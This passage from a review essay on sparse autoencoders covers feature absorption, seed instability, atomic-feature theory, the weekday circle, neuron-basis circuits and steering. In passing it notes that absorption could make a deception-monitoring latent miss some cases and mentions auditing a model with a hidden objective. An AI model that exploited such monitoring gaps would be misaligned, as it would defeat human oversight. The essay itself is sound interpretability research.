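The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A decoder direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can turn towards it until their cosine similarity is 0.6 and still have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of being able to reach a given feature exactly, but it can still move much closer to it.

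This matters because the soft-frozen version is the only one that matches full training on causal editing, while the fully frozen versions do clearly worse. Across the layers, models and designs in the study's main tables, full training beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing and 21 of 30 on sparse probing. Benchmark scores do depend on what an autoencoder learns, but too weakly for a high score to show that its features are the model's own.

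### Why a latent can skip cases it should cover

A latent that corresponds to a feature may still fire on only some of the cases it should, like the "city" latent that stops firing on London. Every text about dogs is also about animals, so separate "animal" and "dog" latents would both have to fire on it. If the dog latent also adds the animal direction, the animal latent can stay off without making the reconstruction worse. If both features have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty coefficient, while the merged one incurs about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an animal latent that fires on cats and horses but not on dogs.

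In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the general one's direction. They first produced it in a toy model with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they appeared independently. But when the researchers made one feature appear only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

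"A is for Absorption" uses spelling to look for absorption in real models, because the right answer is known for every token. One latent at layer 3 of Gemma 2 seems to detect tokens that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", although the model can correctly output that word's first letter and a linear probe can read it from the activation. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction has only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the probe's "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

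Chanin and colleagues then checked that the model uses this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less likely to answer S. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Absorption was more common in wider or sparser dictionaries. The team thinks its count is too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one specific latent clearly activates in its place.

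Absorption is worse than the ordinary splitting of a general latent into specific ones. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for a lower-case l. Anyone who finds both can combine them without losing anything. But the "starts with S" latent looks complete, and its gaps don't follow any rule a user would guess. Someone monitoring a model with a latent for deception would have no warning that a more specific latent was firing in its place for some kinds of deception.

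Absorption can occur even when the model has a "starts with S" feature. Chanin and colleagues could detect it only because a probe found the feature's direction in the activations and the model's answers depended on that direction. The autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by grouping the model's features differently from how the model does.

### Other sizes and other seeds

If a dictionary listed the model's real features, changing its size shouldn't change what counts as a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether the features in a dictionary are canonical units, meaning that they form a unique and complete list and cannot be divided further.

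"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by "stitching", or moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of the moved latents could only replace similar ones in the smaller autoencoder. Others improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. This is not very surprising, given that even an autoencoder with 34 million latents lacked ones for some London boroughs.

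To test whether latents can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Many latents broke down into combinations of simpler ones, such as a latent for Einstein that became "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Absorption would produce latents like this, since it adds the directions for general concepts to specific latents. But a meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse sums, so there is no more reason to think its components are indivisible than to think the original latents are. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

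A stricter test keeps the dictionary size, the data and its order the same, and changes only the random numbers from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test using autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Latents come in no particular order, so they paired each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that were most similar overall. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vector and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were.

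The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a given one still appeared in none of the other eight. These unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in another run fired on characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. So a sensible label doesn't show that a second run would find the same latent.

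In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream and calculated how often each latent in one run had a match in the others. The average was about 75%. About 52% of the latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Agreement between runs looks higher here than in Paulo and Belrose's results partly because the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

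Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents from the reconstruction, then four times as many unstable ones to make up for how rarely those fire. Removing the unstable latents still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The descriptions of unstable latents were more often about surface details, such as fragments of words. GPT-5 could tell stable latents from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

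The unstable directions changed individually from run to run, but together they filled much the same region of activation space. This can happen when several features lie in one plane. Many different sets of directions can describe positions in that plane, so two runs may find the same plane but divide it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which were confined to a plane. The latents for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those for the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in GPT-2. Where it does, the model may represent something definite in that region, but which individual latents appear depends on chance during training.

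Longer training doesn't remove the problem, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, got more agreement by penalising large weights in the autoencoder. In Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty killed about 90% of the latents, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384, so the number of recurring latents rose from at most 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would bring much of the same benefit.

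In one test, stability across seeds distinguished a trained model from an untrained one, but interpretability scores did not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents still got descriptions that scored well, but hardly any recurred across seeds. So the stable latents in the trained GPT-2 probably reflect something the model learned.

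Features that recur across seeds may still be the wrong units, because an autoencoder can make the same mistake every time. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so a merged "dog and animal" latent could be stable. The most stable designs are also not necessarily the most accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found that ReLU autoencoders agree across seeds more than TopK ones do. However, the ReLU autoencoders explained less of the variance in GPT-2 at similar sparsity. TopK also recovered the most features from synthetic data.

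### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries would vary in this way even if models had a definite set of features. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set of $M$. They call these directions atoms, and assume they are distinct enough that the sum determines which are present. They prove that if texts combine the atoms in enough ways, no other description is as economical, and a smaller dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once.

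Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, and they reproduce activations only roughly. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle: a dictionary trained at the right sparsity finds the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries find more of them. Number the atoms from the most to the least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is present in a text. A dictionary with $m$ latents is sure to recover atom $i$ if

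$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum measures how much the dictionary has to leave out. It shrinks as $m$ grows, so rarer atoms begin to qualify.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who has a very small vocabulary and sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. The person could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree in a field. Having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" also uses two words and covers more situations.

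If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms that a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For 131,072 latents, that number is about 362 times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Autoencoders recovered a much larger share in simulations, so the case for the theory rests mainly on its predictions.

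Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector so that software can compare texts by meaning. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents.

If small dictionaries find the most common atoms, many of their latents should reappear in every larger one. At size 4,096, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. At size 32,768, only about 49% and 39% had a match in every larger dictionary, even though there were just two.

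Dictionaries trained on different texts should also overlap, since some atoms are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match across training sets. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

The third and most surprising prediction is that general latents that disappear through splitting should return once a dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues followed the latent for words starting with "a" in the Gemini model. In a dictionary of 512 latents, it fired on at least 88% of the words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on every "ah" word but on only 24% of the "ab" words, and separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each taken over part of the "a" direction. With 131,072, a latent for "a" again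 fired on at least 93% of the words in each group.

They call the mixed directions molecules. In their view, a latent such as the one for Einstein, which breaks down into simpler parts, appears because the dictionary is too small or too sparse. This would explain Leask and colleagues' results and still allow for atoms to exist.

Merging saves a latent, so it is less obvious how a general latent can return. Part of the reason is that Peng and colleagues used TopK autoencoders and let the larger ones use more latents per text, up to 128 instead of 32. TopK fixes the number of active latents, so an autoencoder with room for both "animal" and "dog" gains less by merging them. When the researchers allowed the smaller autoencoders 128 latents too, the dip in the "a" latent disappeared, so too strict a sparsity limit was probably the main cause.

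The theorem also depends on an assumption about feature strengths. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, every feature has strength 1, so a merged latent always adds the right amount of "animal". Suppose instead that "dog" has strength 2 in some text and "animal" has strength 1. A merged latent with value 2 adds twice as much "animal" as it should, and the animal latent can't correct this because it would need the value −1 and latents can't be negative. Peng and colleagues assume that such cases occur, and in these cases merging makes the reconstruction less accurate. Experiments have to establish whether they are common enough in language models to prevent merging, and Chanin and colleagues' results are discouraging. In Gemma 2, dictionaries with 65,000 latents had more absorption than those with 16,000.

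The theory fits the results from different random seeds better. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini dictionaries from a new random start and found matches for 92% of latents at size 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose had also found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow, and concluded that autoencoders seem to diverge with scale. But the number of matching latents in the Gemini dictionaries rose with size, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. This would be expected if each larger dictionary learned more of the common atoms and also had more latents left over for rare atoms that it couldn't learn consistently.

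The theory also implies that common latents should be the stable ones, and mostly they are. In Peng and colleagues' larger dictionaries, a latent's frequency predicted fairly well whether it would persist in even larger ones. The stable latents in GPT-2 fired more than twice as often as the unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often tended to recur in every run, but that many orphans fired more often than the average shared latent.

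Some of the agreement may come from how researchers count matches. All these studies of seeds and sizes use a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the cutoff, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them. A "dog and animal" molecule in a small dictionary would therefore count as a match for a pure "dog" latent in a larger one, although the theory is about this difference.

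The recovery principle also applies only if training gets reasonably close to the best possible dictionary. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with equally common features, three of the four designs didn't get that close. They missed nearly all the features, which the theory doesn't explain, since they had a latent available for each one. A model could therefore have atoms that a given autoencoder can't find.

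The reply is further limited because it uses embedding models. An embedding is a final summary of a text, whereas a residual stream activation belongs to one token and is still used by later layers, so it may contain much that doesn't describe the text's content. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next step. For now, the best evidence of a stable core in a language model comes from GPT-2, where about half of the latents recur in nearly every run. The overlap was 30% in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, with a dictionary eight times the size. Nobody yet knows whether the other 70% are mostly rare features that a better dictionary would find consistently or arbitrary ways of dividing up the same space.

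## Why might a list of discrete features be the wrong goal?

Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is a sum of atoms, and work out when a dictionary will recover them. Other researchers doubt the assumption. If much of a model's computation doesn't use separate features, there is no complete list of them for a better autoencoder to find.

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Smith trained sparse autoencoders on the Google DeepMind team that released Gemma Scope, and published *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) days after that release. Smith separates two claims that researchers often conflate. The weak hypothesis is that models represent some concepts as directions. The strong hypothesis is that a model's whole computation consists of operations on such directions. The strong version that Lee and colleagues describe requires only that all features be linear,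 whereas Smith's rules out any computation without features.

Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one speculative. Finding thousands of directions that match concepts confirms only the weak one. Researchers also tend to assume that a person can understand each direction on its own, for example as "Arabic text" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". If both that assumption and the strong hypothesis are true, a large enough catalogue of labelled features would describe the model completely. Some safety proposals depend on this. *Toy Models of Superposition* raises the idea of checking whether each of a model's features is safe. This check would miss any behaviour that doesn't have a feature behind it.

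A direction could also be important to the computation and still have no sensible label. A program that repeats a step five times keeps a counter, and the counter's value doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a transformer keeps a similar variable, the texts on which it is largest may have nothing visible in common, and researchers using the usual labelling procedure would dismiss it as uninterpretable. Smith sees no good reason to rule out such counters in transformers, but doesn't claim that they exist.

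A longer list of features can even hide structure. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary may learn nine latents, one for each combination, instead of the six directions the model uses. Smith compares this to a Borges story in which a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name, such as "Olimar" or "Gas", and can't see why this is the opposite of a number system.

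Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If we explain how a chess player chooses a move by saying that the player consults a mental board, we still have to explain how the player chooses a move on that board, which is much the same problem. The explanation eventually has to end in a process that produces the right moves without looking up a rule, which Dennett calls tacit representation. A network might likewise tacitly represent how knights move because many of its circuits and heuristics conform to the rule, even though no direction stands for it.

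Templeton and colleagues couldn't find features for some London boroughs in their largest dictionary, and they took the gaps as a sign that many features remained undiscovered. That follows only if a model needs a direction for each thing it has learned.

Defenders of dictionaries can accept much of this. Dennett's argument shows that features can't be the whole explanation, but few people would object to adding an account of how the weights compute one feature from others, and that account would cover the tacit knowledge. The argument does weaken the hope of checking a model for safety by reading the list of features alone.

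Smith also never said that sparse autoencoders were useless, since they need only the weak hypothesis and some superposition. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have called the strong hypothesis wrong outright, and that people still found sparse autoencoders valuable for exploration and debugging. Smith had also noted that strong versions of the hypothesis predict that a good enough autoencoder will converge on one set of features, which nobody had seen even in toy models. That is no longer quite right, because TopK recovered nearly all the features in Korznikov and colleagues' easier synthetic test, and about half of the latents in GPT-2 recur across seeds. But the strong hypothesis predicts far more convergence than the GPT-2 result shows.

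### Structure in the data and structure in the model

An autoencoder trained on one layer learns only from that layer's activations, not from the weights the model applies to them. Its training therefore can't distinguish patterns the model uses from patterns that are merely present in the data.

Suppose a network uses a person's height and shoe size each for a separate, unrelated prediction. Tall people tend to have big feet, so the activations lie close to a line. A dictionary trained on them may well learn a latent for "large person", although no weight in the network combines the two numbers. Real text contains many such regularities, and a model with limited capacity can't have learned to use them all. They still remain in its activations, because activations are transformed versions of the text.

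The reverse can happen too, when the direction that the model uses doesn't stand out in the activations. Take three neurons that compute ReLU($x$), ReLU($x-1$) and ReLU($x-2$), and suppose the next layer combines them as

$$1\cdot\text{ReLU}(x) + 2\cdot\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\cdot\text{ReLU}(x-2)$$

For $x$ = 1, 2 and 3 the result is 1, 4 and 9, so the network is computing $x^2$. The activations at these points are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). The next layer reads only the direction (1, 2, 2). The activations also vary along (2, −1, 0), but this is at right angles to (1, 2, 2), so that variation doesn't affect the result. Someone who studied only the activations, and not the next layer's weights, would have no reason to prefer one direction to the other. In a real model, thousands of such computations may overlap in one layer.

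Smith's example of coloured shapes raises the same difficulty. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, or six, one for each colour and each shape. The sparsity penalty favours nine because each coloured shape then activates one latent instead of two. This is a mistake if later layers use colour and shape separately, but we can't tell whether they do from the activations at this layer.

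Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. They compare this to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

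Many latents from Gerasimov and colleagues' untrained copy of GPT-2 got good descriptions, which supports the warning. But stability across seeds distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, so at least some of what a dictionary finds depends on training.

The most direct answer to the objection is to change a latent's value and observe the effect on the model's output. When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error latent to a high value, Claude 3 Sonnet invented an error message. This gave them evidence about the later layers as well as the data, because it showed that the model doesn't ignore the latent entirely. It doesn't establish that the latent is the model's own unit, since pushing along (1, 1, 1) in the example above would also change the computed square. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, use more information about the computation but have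 the same problem. If a layer only rotates its input, any pattern in the data that the model doesn't use passes through intact, and the transcoder may learn latents for it.

How much this matters depends on what the dictionary is used for. A "red square" latent still reliably indicates that something red is present, even if the model represents red and square separately. That might be enough for monitoring, but it could seriously mislead someone trying to work out how the model reaches its answers.

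### The circle of weekdays

A list of features usually treats each one as a single direction with a strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argued that some representations need at least two dimensions and lose something when researchers split them.

Any two-dimensional feature has two coordinates, so the definition has to exclude cases that are really two features side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions. One is that the parts are statistically independent:

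$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

A feature with several dimensions can be split into simpler features in two cases. In the first, its parts vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of a place roughly might. In the second, its parts are never active together, as with directions for different breeds of dog. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift allows it to be split in either way.

The days of the week are the standard example. Put Monday at (1, 0) on a circle and move 51.4 degrees, a seventh of a full turn, for each later day. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on round to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The coordinates depend on each other. If the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is −0.22, the second must be 0.97 or −0.97. They also aren't mutually exclusive, since both are non-zero on every day except Monday. Rotating the axes doesn't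 make them independent or mutually exclusive.

Engels and colleagues found this circle using sparse autoencoders. Two directions can describe any position in a plane, but most days would need both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An autoencoder is more likely to learn many latents that each cover a small part of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for irreducible shapes. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on their measure of irreducibility, and all three formed circles in the right order.

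A circle would suit calendar arithmetic. To answer "Two days from Monday is", a model could start at Monday and move two sevenths of the way around the circle to Wednesday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144. GPT-2 has the circles too but got almost every question wrong, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

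To test whether the two larger models used the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for one day to another day's position on the circle. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average, so that information about the original day stored elsewhere in the activation couldn't affect the answer. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. So the plane contained nearly all the information about the day that the later layers used.

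Engels and colleagues accept that the circular features they found are linear in the broad sense, because they lie in a flat plane. They dispute the claim that features are one-dimensional, which Olah later separated from linearity. They found few other interpretable multidimensional features and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

Evidence conflicts on the stronger claim that positions between the days on the circle also have meaning. Engels and colleagues saw hints of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the circle is better described as seven separate states.

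They fitted a smooth ring through the average activation for each day of the week, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Then they moved activations around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. Steps between weekdays had a much larger effect than steps near a weekday. The stable regions around each weekday also extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel. Other researchers had seen smooth changes when they moved activations around the ring, but they had done this close to the model's output, where few layers remained to sharpen the difference between days.

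Time of day shifted activations along the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy", which have nothing to do with time, caused similar shifts. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway to the next day. This moved the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a different direction, found by comparing "late" with "early" prompts, moved it by more than an hour.

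Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps in the ring either. With "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. This fits rather well with Olah's rule that scaling a vector represents intensity, since a less certain Monday gets a shorter Monday vector.

The result partly restores the case for discrete features. A dictionary with a latent for each day would capture most of what Gupta and colleagues found. It would not show that the days are in order around a circle, and the plane still counts as irreducible under Engels and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require continuity. But it is now less clear that the model uses this order. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama answered calendar questions using ordinary base-10 addition, despite having a circular representation.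 They also cite work showing that correlations in training text can produce such circles, so here too the structure may reflect the data rather than the model's computation.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weekdays may be a poor test of the general claim because there are only seven of them. Colour would be a fairer test because it varies continuously. They also caution that part of the staircase comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and that researchers don't fully understand why stable regions arise.

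### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) favour a more radical change, from searching for parts to studying representations from the top down. In this approach, a researcher starts with a property of the whole model's behaviour, such as honesty, and looks for a pattern in the activations that goes with it. The pattern can span any number of neurons or latents, and researchers can use it without breaking it down further.

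The main argument against a list of discrete features is that models may be too complex for one to describe. Smith makes a related point by quoting the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who wrote that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex". On this view, deep learning succeeded because researchers stopped building their own ideas about the structure of the world into their models, so it would be odd if the finished models turned out to be tidy collections of human concepts. Smith adds that bigger dictionaries may not help, because they can just memorise more special cases, whereas bigger language models get better at a task that stays the same.

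Complexity is only a limited argument against studying parts, because a system too complex to understand as a whole can still use a manageable number of parts for a given task. Top-down study also depends on the researcher asking the right question, and it is easy to ask a slightly wrong one. In the Othello work, probes for black and white discs did badly because the model represented discs as "mine" and "yours". Even an imperfect list of parts might have helped researchers find the better question.

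### The model's own neurons as the parts

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged both camps in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, arguing that discrete units exist and that no one needs to train an autoencoder to get them. Earlier work had compared autoencoders with the outputs of MLP layers, which mix the neurons together and whose axes aren't special. They argued that this was the wrong comparison and used the neurons' own activations instead.

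They tested how many units a model needs in order to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like" it should prefer "does" to "do". The measure is the gap $m$ between the scores for the right verb and the wrong one. The researchers kept the most influential neurons, fixed the others at their average values, and calculated

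$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the gap with every neuron fixed. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron fixed and 3.8 with only the chosen ones working, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the opposite and fixed only the chosen neurons, which should destroy the preference.

For subject-verb agreement, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, so neuron circuits were as small as circuits made of latents from an autoencoder trained on the same layers. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error. Subject-verb agreement is an easy case, however, with short sentences built from templates. Arora and colleagues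 also studied questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps.

Cammarata makes a much broader claim, estimating that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata therefore puts more weight on why different things share a neuron. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated inputs, but its history shows how they are connected.

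Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Since only the architecture changed, this suggests that superposition isn't simply the result of a network having more features than neurons.

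Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire made more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model replaces one large MLP with many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

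Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, and even a label as broad as "stop" for the latent that fires on "don't stop" could do well on it. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The researchers still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

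In Anthropic's study of neuron outputs, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, so a fact doesn't have a neuron of its own. But most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact, so a person can still interpret them.

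Neurons and sparse autoencoders may suit different places in the model. Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The residual stream has a greater need for compression, while overlapping features in every layer would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. If this is right, the neurons may be clean units of computation even though the residual stream they all write to holds overlapping features. Most large dictionaries and most steering work on the residual stream.

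Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model, and inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. As models in a family got larger, they needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across Gemma 3. But the number of neurons grew faster than the share fell, so the count per token went up in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

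| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Tigges and colleagues left out the one shared expert that is always on in the model Goodfire tested. When inneratom-ai included its neurons, the share kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to 18%. Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already grouped similar tokens, and a simple clustering method did nearly as well. Goodfire's model routes tokens differently, and inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on it.

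Each neuron may still be readable, but this matters less if explaining a single token takes hundreds of thousands of them. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons are enough for one choice between two verbs, while inneratom-ai counts the neurons needed to keep predictions intact on general text. A practical neuron-based method will probably have to choose a narrow question first.

The choice of test texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that people took up interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so descriptions that hold on familiar text are the least informative. The post suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to break a model's safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Labels for autoencoder latents need to be tested on such texts too.

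### The premises of the case for steering

The critics' arguments are often taken to support steering, but they do so only with some further steps. Written out, the case is:

1. Models have no canonical list of features for researchers to find.
2. Researchers can find useful directions without such a list.
3. The purpose of finding directions is to control what a model does.

Therefore researchers should look directly for directions that change the behaviour they care about, instead of training a dictionary first.

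The first premise matters less than its prominence in the debate suggests. If the other two are true, it makes sense to skip the dictionary even if a perfect list of features exists, and if they are false, the lack of such a list is not a reason to use steering.

The later evidence is also most divided on this premise. The latents that change with the random seed and the gaps left by absorption support it, while the stable half of GPT-2's dictionary and Peng and colleagues' results on embedding models count against it. Neurons complicate the premise further, because everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons, and together they reproduce its MLP layers exactly. That makes them a unique and complete list, which no trained dictionary is. It is less clear whether they are also the smallest meaningful units, since a single fact can involve many of them.

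The second premise has the best support. In a small, unintended example from Gupta and colleagues, a direction found by simply comparing "late" and "early" prompts changed the predicted hour, while the carefully fitted ring did not. Hewitt found a single vector that steers for four tasks at four strengths, so a direction can evidently be useful without representing any one concept. This supports the premise, but it also gives reason to doubt that successful steering reveals the model's representation of something. The premise doesn't show that lists are useless for control, though. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons, which require no training to find, steer about as well as trained methods.

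The third premise is a choice of aim, so no experiment can settle it. Google DeepMind's turn from reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly makes control more of a priority, but safety work also includes finding out what is wrong with a model. Researchers have to know which behaviour they are looking for before they can collect examples of it and build a steering vector, so an auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden objective but doesn't know what it is can't start with this method.

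## Do sparse autoencoder features help to detect, debug and audit?

A dictionary can be useful even if its latents aren't the model's own units. Researchers can test its usefulness by checking whether it outperforms a simpler method on a task outside interpretability, such as spotting dangerous requests. The simpler method is usually a linear probe for detection, and may be a search through the training data for an audit.

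### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the Google DeepMind team that had built Gemma Scope ran such a test. They tried to detect harmful intent in messages to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A message counted as harmful if the user was asking for help to do harm, whether or not the model complied.

They expected a probe on a few of the dictionary's latents to handle unfamiliar messages better than a linear probe on the full activation. The linear probe uses every entry of the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe restricted to a few latents is less able to do this, and if the latents match real concepts, it should rely on the relevant ones.

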